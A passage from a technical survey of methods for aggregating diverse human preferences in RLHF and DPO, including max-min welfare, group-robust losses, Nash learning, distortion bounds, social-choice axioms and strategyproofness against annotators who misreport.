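where w_g is the group's share of the data. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. With more groups, it measures how much further group g is from some other group than any third group is.

The proof starts from the fact that pooled training reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities. If a group is both small and unusual, this average is far from the group's own probabilities. A small change in the coefficients changes choice probabilities only slightly, so the pooled coefficients must also be far from the group's. If two groups supply 10 and 90 percent of the data, the lower bound on this distance is nine times as large for the minority as for the majority. A further theorem translates the distance into lost value, relative to the best policy for that group.

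The theorem therefore measures harm by regret, although MaxMin-RLHF protects the lowest reward. It is also narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests, because it rules out only the reward that pooled training finds. A single reward can still lead to the max-min policy if it gives the groups the right weights, as the section on weighted sums explained. And when groups want opposite things, no shared policy, including the one from MaxMin-RLHF, can match every group's own best policy.

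MaxMin-RLHF does not need group labels, but it has to know which comparisons came from the same person. It works as follows:

1. Start with one reward model for each cluster of annotators.
2. Assign each annotator to the cluster whose reward model best predicts all of that person's choices together.
3. Refit each reward model on its own annotators' comparisons, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.
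4. Estimate every cluster's value under the current policy.
5. Take a PPO step towards a higher reward for the cluster with the lowest value, subject to the KL penalty. Then return to step 4.

Each PPO step changes the policy only slightly, so the method avoids the large swings that occur when every new set of weights leads to a completely new policy. But step 4 compares the fitted rewards directly, so their arbitrary constants can determine which cluster counts as worst off.

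In a first experiment, 80 percent of simulated annotators preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20 percent preferred short ones. GPT-2 trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews but ignored length. The max-min version wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so the experiment shows that the method takes a minority into account, but not how it handles conflicting preferences.

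In a larger test with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated the annotators, using prompts that described three pairs of contrasting preferences. On one pair, when the two groups were equally large, a pooled reward model ordered 67 percent of one group's test comparisons correctly and 70 percent of the other's. When one group had ten times as many annotators, accuracy was 72 percent for the majority and 42 percent for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The clustering step put every simulated annotator in the right cluster by the fourth round.

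Chakraborty and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare each trained model with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. The table shows the win rate for whichever group did worse.

| Preference pair | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled reward, equal groups | Pooled reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| P3 | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

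MaxMin-RLHF learned its rewards from equally large groups, so the fair comparison is with the middle column. Its advantage is smaller there than in the last column, at 0.8 to 5.5 points. With only 50 prompts, differences of that size could be due to chance.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, studied the case where the worst-off group also has little data. They repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups came close to parity only once the minority share reached about 20 percent. Below that, the minority's scores fell well short of those from a policy trained on its true reward. MaxMin-RLHF trains each group's reward model only on that group's comparisons, and protecting a group helps little if the model has learned its preferences badly.

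Their remedy, like the shared lists of Zhong and colleagues, uses the whole dataset to learn what the groups have in common. On sentiment, mathematical reasoning and single-turn dialogue, this raised win rates over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20 percent, with the clearest gains for small minorities. *MPO* (2025) instead mixes policies after training, citing practical limitations of the max-min approach.

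Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, in their model, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose own optimal policy has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability most evenly over the responses. The "worst-off" group may therefore be the one with the weakest preferences among responses. The equivalence can hold only for particular choices of zero point on each group's reward scale, because adding a constant to a group's rewards changes its value but not its optimal policy. The extra data that their guarantee requires grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest difference in entropy between groups, so halving Δ multiplies the extra data by sixteen.

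### Highest loss: Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid reward models altogether. They compute the ordinary DPO loss separately on each group's comparisons and minimise the largest:

min_π max_g L_DPO(π, D_g),

where D_g is the data from group g. The groups need labels. Each group has a weight α_g, and training repeats these steps:

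1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset, and note its group g.
2. Compute its DPO loss, multiplied by N/N_g, where N is the size of the dataset and N_g is the number of comparisons from that group.
3. Multiply α_g by the exponential of a small constant times this loss, then rescale all the weights to add up to one.
4. Take a DPO step on the comparison, multiplied by α_g and again by N/N_g.

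The factor N/N_g corrects for comparisons from small groups turning up less often. If a group supplies a fifth of the data, each of its comparisons counts five times as much, so the weights respond to accumulated loss rather than group size. For convex losses, which include DPO when only the last layer of the model is trained, the average of the policies' parameters over T steps approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T.

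Developers who find minimising only the largest loss too conservative can minimise a weighted mix of the largest and average losses. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose the weights.

The method is less relevant to a shared policy than it first appears, because the researchers put the group's name into the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. They prove that maximizing the lowest group value, after subtracting the KL penalty, then gives every group its own optimal policy, as ordinary training would. No group has to give anything up for another, so the weights matter only because a real model has limited capacity and data. A policy that doesn't see the group's name has to compromise, and for two opposed groups and one pair of responses, the compromise is the coin flip from the earlier example.

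### What a high loss means

A group's average loss is the entropy of its members' choices, which no model can remove, plus the extra loss from predicting those choices badly.

Suppose both groups prefer A to C, but group 1 chooses A 90 percent of the time and group 2 only 60 percent. Even with perfect predictions, the loss would be 0.33 for group 1 and 0.67 for group 2. The policy that minimizes the higher of the two groups' losses predicts 60 percent for everyone. This raises group 1's loss to 0.55, and group 2 still counts as worst off, even though its loss of 0.67 is the lowest it can have.

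Group 2's choices could be more even because its members care less about the difference, answer carelessly or disagree with each other. The task may also be harder, so that the model cannot predict the group's choices well even when it trains on them alone. Giving such a group extra weight can harm the other groups a lot and achieve little.

High loss is a good sign of poor treatment when every group answers equally consistently and is equally easy to learn. The unavoidable part of the loss is then the same for every group, so the group with the highest loss is the one whose preferences the policy predicts worst. When the groups differ, a developer could subtract from each group's loss the loss that a model trained on that group alone can reach. In the example at the start of this section, with β = 1, subtracting the entropy changes how often the best policy gives A from 50 percent to 64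 percent, which is closer to the regret solution of 75 percent.

Asking people to compare the same pair of responses more than once can show why a group's loss is high. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* compares how often two people disagree on a pair with how often one person gives two different answers. If choices count as 1 and −1, the gap between these rates is half the variance of people's average answers. In an evenly split group whose members all know what they want, two people disagree half the time and nobody contradicts themselves. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are 50 percent, and giving the group more weight will not help. The same rates also appear when people find the responses equally good but have to pick one, and telling these cases apart requires an option to abstain. The comparison overstates lasting disagreement if people remember their first answers.

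In one example from the experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, the loss and the reward diverge. They simulated two groups with 300 comparisons and measured the worst group's loss and its reward error, a form of regret that measures how far the model's top-ranked response falls short of the group's true favourite. When the groups differed only in size, the method did little better than weighting each group by the inverse of its size. When they also differed in how easy their preferences were to learn, it usually did clearly better on both measures.

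In one setting, though, the version based on identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss, reduced the worst group's loss but increased its reward error compared with ordinary IPO. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. The DPO version had the lowest worst-group reward error there.

They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey answers from different countries. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, each with 309 to 712 questions. For each question, the preferred response was the country's most common answer, and the rejected response was a random other answer. Over five runs, the IPO version of the method improved the worst-off country's loss and accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries.

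Training put more weight on two countries whose answers the model had predicted badly before preference training began, and Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the original language model struggled with those answers. The dataset always treats a country's most common answer as the preferred one, whether it has 40 or 95 percent support. This removes most of the noise in people's choices, so a high loss is a fairly good sign that the model treats a country poorly. It also removes any information about how divided a country is.

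### Largest regret: EM-DPO and min-max regret aggregation

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) starts without group labels or reward models. Its first algorithm, EM-DPO, uses expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting mixtures, to sort annotators into groups while training a DPO policy for each.

1. Make K copies of the reference policy, one for each assumed group, and give the groups equal shares of the population.
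2. For each annotator, use every policy's induced reward to calculate the probability of all that person's choices. Multiply by the group's share and rescale the results to add up to one. This gives the annotator's probability of belonging to each group.
3. Set each group's share to the average of these probabilities.
4. Train each policy with DPO on all the comparisons, weighting every comparison by the probability that its annotator belongs to the policy's group. Then return to step 2.

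For example, suppose an annotator makes three choices, and the first policy gives each a probability of 0.7 while the second gives each 0.4. If the two groups have equal shares, the annotator belongs to the first group with probability 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.4³), or 84 percent. MaxMin-RLHF would assign the annotator only to the first cluster, whereas EM-DPO would also train the second policy on the same choices, with less weight.

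The result is a separate policy π_g for each group. To combine them into one, Chidambaram and colleagues use regret:

R_g(π) = E[r_g under π_g] − E[r_g under π].

Neither policy's reward is known, but DPO's equation expresses r_g as β log(π_g/π_ref) + β log Z_g(x). The second term depends only on the prompt, and both averages are over the same prompts, so it cancels when they are subtracted. The regret is therefore the average of β log(π_g/π_ref) over the responses of π_g, minus its average over the responses of π. In the original A/B/C example with β = 1, group 1's own policy has an average reward of 0.66 and always answering B gives 0.5, so the regret is 0.16. With β log(π_g/π_ref) as the reward, the averages are 0.08 and −0.08, which also differ by 0.16.

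The unknown zero point is gone, though comparing regrets between groups still needs a common unit.

The KL penalty also holds π_g close to the reference policy, so another policy can earn the group more than its own does. Always answering A earns group 1 a reward of 1, for example, which is a regret of −0.34. The method counts negative regrets as zero and looks for the policy that minimises

max_g max(R_g(π), 0) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

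Solving this directly would require the program to generate responses from the current policy throughout training and score them with all K policies. The version that the researchers tested is cheaper:

1. Start from the reference policy, with equal weights on the groups.
2. Weight each annotator by the sum of the group weights, each multiplied by the annotator's probability of belonging to that group.
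3. Run weighted DPO on all the comparisons for a few batches.
4. Estimate every group's regret under the new policy, raise the weights of groups with high regret, and return to step 2.

Step 3 pools the groups again by fitting an average of sigmoids for any given weights. This introduces distortions, so the method may not find the policy with the smallest maximum regret even if the weights are right.

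A third version needs no further training. It calculates each group's regret under each group's policy, then finds the best probabilities for choosing one of those policies at random. In the example at the start of this section, if one group's policy always gives A and the other's always gives C, it uses the first 75 percent of the time. But such a mixture gives a response only as often as the groups' own policies do on average, so a compromise that is nobody's favourite will rarely appear, even if everyone finds it acceptable.

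### Results with simulated annotators

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their methods with Mistral 7B on two datasets. For one, GlobalOpinionQA, they simulated 1,500 annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with each country making up 15 to 35 percent of the population. Each annotator answered 32 questions at random, following the real distribution of answers in their country, and a second answer served as the rejected response.

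The other dataset has 990 phrases describing personality traits, such as "act wild and crazy". Annotators with one of three artificial personalities chose phrases that suited them, and each annotator made only one choice. Two of the personalities, each held by 30 percent of the population, were exact opposites.

| Largest regret of any group | GlobalOpinionQA | Personality data |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret aggregation | 1.73 | 3.44 |
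| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of the groups' policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

On GlobalOpinionQA, the largest regret of any group was 46 percent lower than with ordinary DPO, and no group's regret rose. On the personality data, the largest regret was 17 percent lower, but another group's regret rose from 1.46 to 1.74.

These are regrets for the groups that EM-DPO inferred. It inferred four groups in the personality data, although only three personalities generated that data. The policies that define the regrets also guided the training, so any error in how they reflect a group's preferences affects both the method and the test.

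The improvement may not come entirely from protecting the worst-off group. Training ran for 20 rounds with a step size of 0.01. If each round multiplied the previous round's weights, a group with a steady regret of 3 would end up with only about 1.8 times the weight of a group with none. The reported regrets leave out the KL penalty, so a policy could lower regret for several groups at once just by moving further from the reference policy. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence would settle this.

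Both GlobalOpinionQA experiments used survey answers from real people, but no people judged the trained models. MaxMin-RLHF used GPT-4 for both its annotators and its judge. So there is good evidence that these methods lower the quantities they target, at least in simulation, but little evidence about whether members of a worst-off group would prefer the resulting model.

### When hidden groups can be told apart

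MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO both estimate the groups from the comparisons. This can be impossible when each person compares only one pair of responses. Two equally large groups with opposite rewards produce an even split on every pair, as in the A/B/C example, so the data are the same whether the groups disagree mildly or strongly.

Asking people to choose among three responses can distinguish two opposed groups from an indifferent population. Suppose two equal groups rate A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and at 0, 2 and 4. Every pairwise comparison still splits evenly. But when people pick their favourite of the three, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the rewards, each group mostly picks its own favourite, so A and C each receive 44 percent of the choices and B only 12 percent. An indifferent population would pick each response a third of the time. With the milder rewards of the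 original example, B's share would be 31 percent, so a developer would need many more choices to notice the difference.

If each person names a favourite among at least three options, the choices of enough people reveal the whole distribution of preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues take this general result from econometrics, where Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012. It assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the features vary freely over some region around zero, that people's preferences are independent of the options they see, and that extreme preferences are not too common.

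*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) builds on earlier proofs that mixtures of Bradley–Terry groups may be unidentifiable even from choices among several options. Fox's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that features connect the rewards of different responses. The flexible rewards of a large language model may not satisfy that assumption, so choices among three options do not guarantee that the mixture can be identified.

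The personality data included opposite personalities to test this prediction. The table shows how often the best available policy for each personality ordered test pairs correctly.

| | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
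| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

As predicted, the third option improved accuracy on the two opposite personalities, but accuracy remained far below what known labels would allow. The third option also gives the learner more information per person, whether or not there are opposed groups. A simpler method, which clustered people by the text they had chosen, gained about 1.5 points on the same two personalities with three options.

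A developer limited to pairwise comparisons can collect many from each person. If the pairs are varied enough, the answers reveal that person's reward, even if someone else has the opposite one. But the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features in the reward, so identifying each person's reward separately is impractical for rich reward models. Pooling data from people with similar tastes makes this easier. On GlobalOpinionQA, where each simulated annotator answered 32 two-option questions, EM-DPO's policies were right for 71 to 77 percent of test pairs, about as often as policies trained with the true country labels. Ordinary DPO was right for 68 to 75 percent, so modeling hidden groups helped only a little on these questions.

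## Combining groups by votes instead of rewards

Voting rules need neither a common zero nor a common unit. The developer only has to estimate how often each group prefers one response to another. The groups' weights then combine these rates:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = Σ_g w_g P_g(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x).

Pooled training starts from the same kind of average, but weights each group by its number of comparisons. Pooled DPO also ranks responses by Borda count, which depends on how often each response appears in the data. A rule that uses only the pairwise rates avoids both problems.

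### The von Neumann winner

The difficulty with pairwise rates is that they can form a cycle. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse the case of three groups with these rankings, for which the weights here are one possible choice:

| Group | Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | y₁ > y₂ > y₃ |
| 2 | 35% | y₂ > y₃ > y₁ |
| 3 | 25% | y₃ > y₁ > y₂ |

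Here y₁ beats y₂ by 65 to 35, y₂ beats y₃ by 75 to 25, and y₃ beats y₁ by 60 to 40. If a policy always gives the same response, a majority would prefer another one. The response that a fitted reward ranks first can depend on which comparisons are missing. If nobody compared y₁ with y₃, y₁ comes first, but if nobody compared y₁ with y₂, y₂ comes first.

The way out is to randomise. Define the margin of y over z as

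N(y,z) = 2P(y preferred to z) − 1,

which is 1 if everyone prefers y, 0 if opinion is evenly split and −1 if everyone prefers z. The *von Neumann winner* is the policy π that maximises

min over π′ of Σ_y Σ_z π(y) π′(z) N(y,z).

This describes a game in which two players each pick a response and the payoff is the margin between the two responses. Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee an advantage, and the value of the game is zero. The von Neumann winner therefore wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy. Social choice theorists call the same rule *maximal lotteries*.

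In a three-way cycle, the policy gives each response with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 0.3 for y₁ over y₂, 0.5 for y₂ over y₃ and 0.2 for y₃ over y₁, so the policy gives y₁ 50 percent of the time, y₂ 20 percent and y₃ 30 percent. We can check this against a rival that always gives y₁. It gains 0.3 in the 20 percent of cases where it meets y₂ and loses 0.2 in the 30 percent where it meets y₃, so it breaks even. Rivals that always give y₂ or y₃ also break even.

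These probabilities don't follow group size. Group 2 is larger than group 3, but its favourite appears less often. An option's probability can also rise when it does worse in a contest. If y₂ beat y₃ by only 70 to 30, with the other contests unchanged, the probability of y₂ would rise from 20 to 22 percent.

A response that beats each other response in a majority vote is called a Condorcet winner. When there is one, the von Neumann winner always gives that response instead of randomising, however narrow the majorities are.

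### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this idea to language models. (The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of a game and has nothing to do with Nash welfare.) Developers first train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. They then look for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′ in

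E[P(π preferred to π′)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The game penalizes both players for moving away from the reference policy. Without these penalties, the solution is the von Neumann winner for each prompt. In practice, the policy trains against an opponent derived from itself, because there are too many possible responses to list them all and solve the game directly.

Pásztor and colleagues compared one such algorithm with ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They built their preference model from HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 dialogues that people had rated on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. The Nash policy scored 60.7 percent against the reinforcement learning policy. Against the original model, the Nash policy scored 72.1 percent and the reinforcement learning policy 59.3 percent. But the scores came from the same preference model that Nash learning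 optimises, and the disagreement came from the five qualities rather than from groups of people.

Their own method replaces the simultaneous game with one in which a leader answers first and a follower tries to improve on the answer. Without a KL penalty, the leader has no reason to randomise. In the cycle, the leader gives y₁, whose worst result is 40 percent, compared with 35 percent for y₂ and 25 percent for y₃. This suits developers who want consistent answers, but the largest group then gets its favourite every time. The follower's responses scored 59.4 percent against the Nash policy's under the preference model, but this method requires generating two responses.

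Zhong and colleagues developed a version for a fixed dataset with group labels. It works on one prompt at a time:

1. For each group and each pair of responses, calculate the group's margin from its recorded wins and losses. If there are no comparisons, set the margin to 0.
2. Average the margins over the groups, giving every group equal weight however many comparisons it supplied.
3. Subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each average margin. The allowance is larger when the group with the least data has few comparisons of that pair.
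4. Solve the game with the reduced margins, which linear programming can do quickly.

With high probability, the resulting policy loses to any other policy by an average margin of at most ε. With n comparisons per group, ε shrinks as 1/√n, but it grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible responses. The method treats every response as a separate item and does not generalize from one to another, so it cannot handle the open-ended output of a language model.

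In a simulation with one prompt, three responses and two groups, the second group supplied twice as many comparisons as the first. As the first group's data grew from 400 to 4,000 comparisons, the method's shortfall approached zero. The shortfall persisted in a version that pooled all the comparisons, because pooling gave the second group double weight.

### What votes leave out

Group labels matter less here than in the welfare methods. They set the weights for averaging the groups' rates, but the average doesn't show which group held which view. In the original A/B/C example, every margin is zero, so every policy is a von Neumann winner. The rule therefore doesn't favor B, the compromise that Nash and egalitarian welfare select.

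The rule also limits how much a strong preference can count. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a group with a larger reward gap chooses more consistently, so its votes partly reflect the strength of its preference. But no group can move a margin by more than its weight. In the earlier example of a minority that finds y₂ offensive, y₂ wins 56 percent of comparisons, and the von Neumann winner always outputs y₂, although y₁ has the higher average reward.

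This failure cannot occur with two equally weighted groups whose Bradley–Terry rewards have a common unit. Zhong and colleagues point out that the average of σ(a) and σ(b) is at least one half exactly when a + b is at least zero, where a and b are the groups' reward gaps. The majority preference then matches the average reward on every pair, so the von Neumann winner is also the utilitarian choice. With three groups, the two can differ. In the summary-length example, the rule always chooses the medium summary because it narrowly beats both others, although it has the lowest average reward.

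### How much average utility votes can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, puts a number on this loss. The analysis assumes that every person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(κ(u(y₁) − u(y₂))). A larger κ means that choices follow utilities more closely. (The paper writes β for κ, which is unrelated to the KL strength.)

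The *distortion* of a method is the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the method's own policy, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the achievable utility. The bounds below are for unlimited data and large κ.

| Method | No limit on KL divergence | Limited KL divergence |
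|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | From about κ to a multiple of κ² | At least exponential in κ |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |

The exact figure for Nash learning is

(κ/2) (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)).

Suppose people choose a response worth 0 over a response worth 1 only one time in a hundred. Then κ = log 99, or about 4.6, and the distortion is 2.34. Nash learning therefore reaches at least 43 percent of the best average utility. For RLHF without a KL limit, the paper's upper bound on distortion is the square of the same formula, or about 5.5 here.

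The proof for Nash learning replaces the sigmoid with straight lines.

1. Let L = 1/4 be the slope of the sigmoid at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ be the slope of the line from its midpoint to its value at κ. For utilities between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂, minus one half, is at most κ(L u(y₁) − ℓ u(y₂)).
2. This bound is linear in the utilities, so it also holds for the pooled win rate and the average utilities.
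3. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility, π*. If U is average utility, then L U(π) − ℓ U(π*) cannot be negative.
4. So U(π*)/U(π) is at most L/ℓ, which is the formula above.

No method can guarantee a smaller loss from one anonymous comparison per person. For example, when κ = 4.6, about 19 percent of people might value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost evenly, so it's impossible to tell from the data which response is special. But its average utility is 0.19, against 0.08 for each of the others. With many responses, a guess almost always misses the special one and loses a factor of 2.3. Shrinking the majority's utilities raises the factor to 2.34. Nash learning attains this limit, so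 it is *minimax optimal*, meaning no other method has a better worst case.

RLHF can do much worse under a KL limit because it depends on the sampling. The next example also uses κ = 4.6.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Suppose the reference policy almost never gives y₃, so the KL limit effectively rules it out and leaves a choice between y₁ and y₂. People prefer y₁ to y₂ 70 percent of the time. But if y₃ makes up 99 percent of the responses in the comparison data, the fitted reward depends mainly on how y₁ and y₂ do against y₃, which y₂ beats 4.9 percent of the time and y₁ 4.6 percent. RLHF then favours y₂, which has about a fifth of the average utility of y₁. In Nash learning the opponent must also stay near the reference policy, so the result depends on how y₁ does against y₂. When developers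 sample the two responses in a pair together instead of independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit.

The bounds favour Nash learning over RLHF and DPO on pooled data, but they don't show that votes are the best a developer can do with group labels. With enough labelled comparisons, a developer can fit a separate reward for each group and recover the average utility exactly, apart from disagreement within groups. The analysis also assumes that utilities can be compared between people, which voting was supposed to avoid. Adding 1 to everybody's utility would change no votes but would bring every distortion closer to 1.

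### Axioms that reward fitting violates

Social choice theorists often judge rules by axioms, which don't require comparable utilities. Zhong and colleagues cite *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Luise Ge and colleagues, which shows that standard ways of fitting a linear reward can violate natural axioms.

One natural requirement is the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response should get the higher fitted reward. To see how this can fail, suppose rewards depend on two features, bluntness and accuracy. Groups 1 and 2 are the same size and give these features weights of (4, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), so they disagree about bluntness but both want accuracy. The dataset has two kinds of pairs. In the first, the blunter response is one point blunter and equally accurate, and it wins 62.5 percent of the time. In the second, the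 blunter response is two points blunter and one point more accurate, and it wins 59.1 percent of the time. The second rate is lower because group 1 was already almost certain of its choice, while the extra bluntness makes group 2 less likely to choose that response.

The only linear reward that fits both rates gives bluntness a weight of 0.51 and accuracy a weight of −0.66. Between two equally blunt responses, it gives the less accurate one a higher score, even though both groups prefer the more accurate one. More data of the same kind would not correct this.

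Another axiom from Ge and colleagues, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted reward produces that ranking. Pooled training violates this axiom in the earlier example of responses F, G and H, because it puts G first even though the ranking F, G, H agrees with every majority.

The von Neumann winner always gives F in that example. It also does well on the Pareto principle. Zhong and colleagues prove that if each group's preferences have no cycles, their offline version rarely chooses a response when there is another that every group likes at least as much. However, halving the bound on this probability takes about 16 times as much data.

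### Influence in proportion to size

If 51 percent of people share a favourite response, the von Neumann winner gives that response every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider this a defect and propose an axiom called population-proportional alignment. In this axiom, a group is everyone who shares the same favourite response to a prompt. If a share w of the population has y as its favourite, the policy should give y with probability at least αw, where α is as close to 1 as possible.

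Picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite would achieve α = 1, but the number of people who rank each option first can't be worked out from pairwise rates. If half the population ranks A > B > C and the other half ranks C > B > A, every comparison splits evenly, as it would if all six rankings were equally common. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the population with two rankings, while a third of people favour it in the population with six.

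The rates do set an upper limit, however. People whose favourite is y prefer it to every alternative, so their share can't exceed the support for y in its worst contest. Call this support u(y). The method gives each response with probability

u(y) / Σ_z u(z).

In the three-group cycle, u is 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the policy matches the groups' sizes exactly. In the A/B/C example with strict rankings, u is 0.5 for every response, so each appears a third of the time. The supporters of A and C therefore get two thirds of their proportional share. In general, α is at least 1/Σu, a bound the developer can calculate from the data.

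With M responses, no algorithm that uses only pairwise rates can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, so the general guarantee is weak when there are many possible responses. The method also assumes that people always answer according to a strict ranking. Random errors pull every rate towards 50 percent, which gives unpopular responses more probability than their support warrants. The axiom depends only on people's first choices, so it gives no weight to a compromise that everyone ranks second.

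No method can satisfy the axiom of proportional influence and also always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards responses with a high u. At one extreme the policy is as proportional as the method allows, and at the other it always gives the response that does best in its worst head-to-head contest.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. One test of the language model used questions about favourite colours with 1,000 simulated people. Two others used GPT-4.1 to simulate groups that differed in expertise or preferred style. The table shows the win rate, against a random film in the film test and against the original model in the others, and α for the worst-served group.

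| Test | Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| | Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Colours | Proportional | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | Proportional | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Style | Proportional | 84.0% | 0.50 |
| | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |

The film results show a trade-off between broad popularity and proportionality. The language-model results are weaker. In the colour test, the worst-served group still got less than a tenth of its proportional share, and in the expertise test the method barely differed from DPO. The last two tests also relied on GPT-4.1 to infer which group each response suited, which adds noise to α.

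### Strategic reporting

People who know how a rule works may gain by answering dishonestly. A Bradley–Terry fit treats consistent answers as strong preferences. In the A/B/C example, group 1 chooses A over C about 73 percent of the time when answering honestly. If its members chose A every time, the group's fitted reward gap between A and C would grow, and the utilitarian rule would pick A instead of producing a tie.

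Under the egalitarian rule, a group can instead gain by seeming indifferent. If group 2 answers so noisily that its fitted rewards halve while the zeros stay fixed, the best mixture of A and C gives C 67 percent of the time, up from 50 percent.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the pessimistic welfare method of Zhong and colleagues is strategyproof, meaning that an annotator can sometimes gain by answering dishonestly. In the paper's example for the second method, option y₁ is worth 0.5 to each of two annotators, while y₂ is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. If both answer honestly, y₁ has the higher total. If the first annotator answers as if y₁ were worthless, y₂ wins, and the first annotator gains 0.25 while the second loses 0.5.

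In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can reduce average welfare from nearly the maximum to almost zero by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

If a method must be strategyproof, meaning that honesty is always each annotator's best strategy, then with k annotators it achieves at most 1/k of the best average welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof treats the problem as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Average welfare can then be very low, either because the fixed voter's favourite is worthless to everyone else or because nobody likes either of the two options.

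Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to lie. They fit a linear reward for each annotator and take the median of each coefficient across annotators instead of the average. Exaggerating a coefficient that is already above the median doesn't move the median. Like Zhong and colleagues, they then choose the policy with the best worst case over the remaining uncertainty.

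An annotator's possible gain from lying shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator. The loss in welfare has two parts, one that shrinks with more annotators and one that shrinks with more comparisons from each. The method assumes that a policy can adjust every feature independently, which a real language model may not be able to do. It suits many individuals better than a few groups, because the median of three groups' coefficients can be far from their average. If one group has a coefficient of 9 and two have 0, the average is 3 but the median is 0, so the strength of the first group's preference has no effect on the result, as in a vote.

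Payments can also discourage annotators from lying. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask annotators for probabilities instead of single choices, and use mechanism design to make truthful reports optimal while the combined result maximises a social welfare function. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, mechanisms of this type rely on payments, often by extending the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which people pay for the harm their reports cause others. In the example with two annotators, the liar would gain 0.25 from the change to y₂ but owe 0.5 for the other annotator's loss, and so would be worse off than if they had told the truth. This requires putting a price on utility, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

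Voting rules can be manipulated too. In the three-group cycle, suppose group 2 values its first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0. If it answers honestly, the von Neumann winner gives it an average value of 0.35. If it pretends to prefer y₃ to y₂, then y₃ beats both other responses by 60 to 40 and appears every time, which gives group 2 a value of 0.5. Under the proportional method, the same lie raises the group's average value only from 0.475 to 0.481.

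Kim and colleagues prove that, under their method, a group with population share w can raise the probability of its favourite to at most (1 + w)/2 by misreporting, so a group of 20 percent cannot raise it above 60 percent. RLHF and Nash learning have no such limit below 100 percent. On the film data, the average gain from manipulation by a single group was 0.061 for RLHF, 0.012 for Nash learning, and 0.0009 for a version of the proportional method with a mild shift towards popular films.
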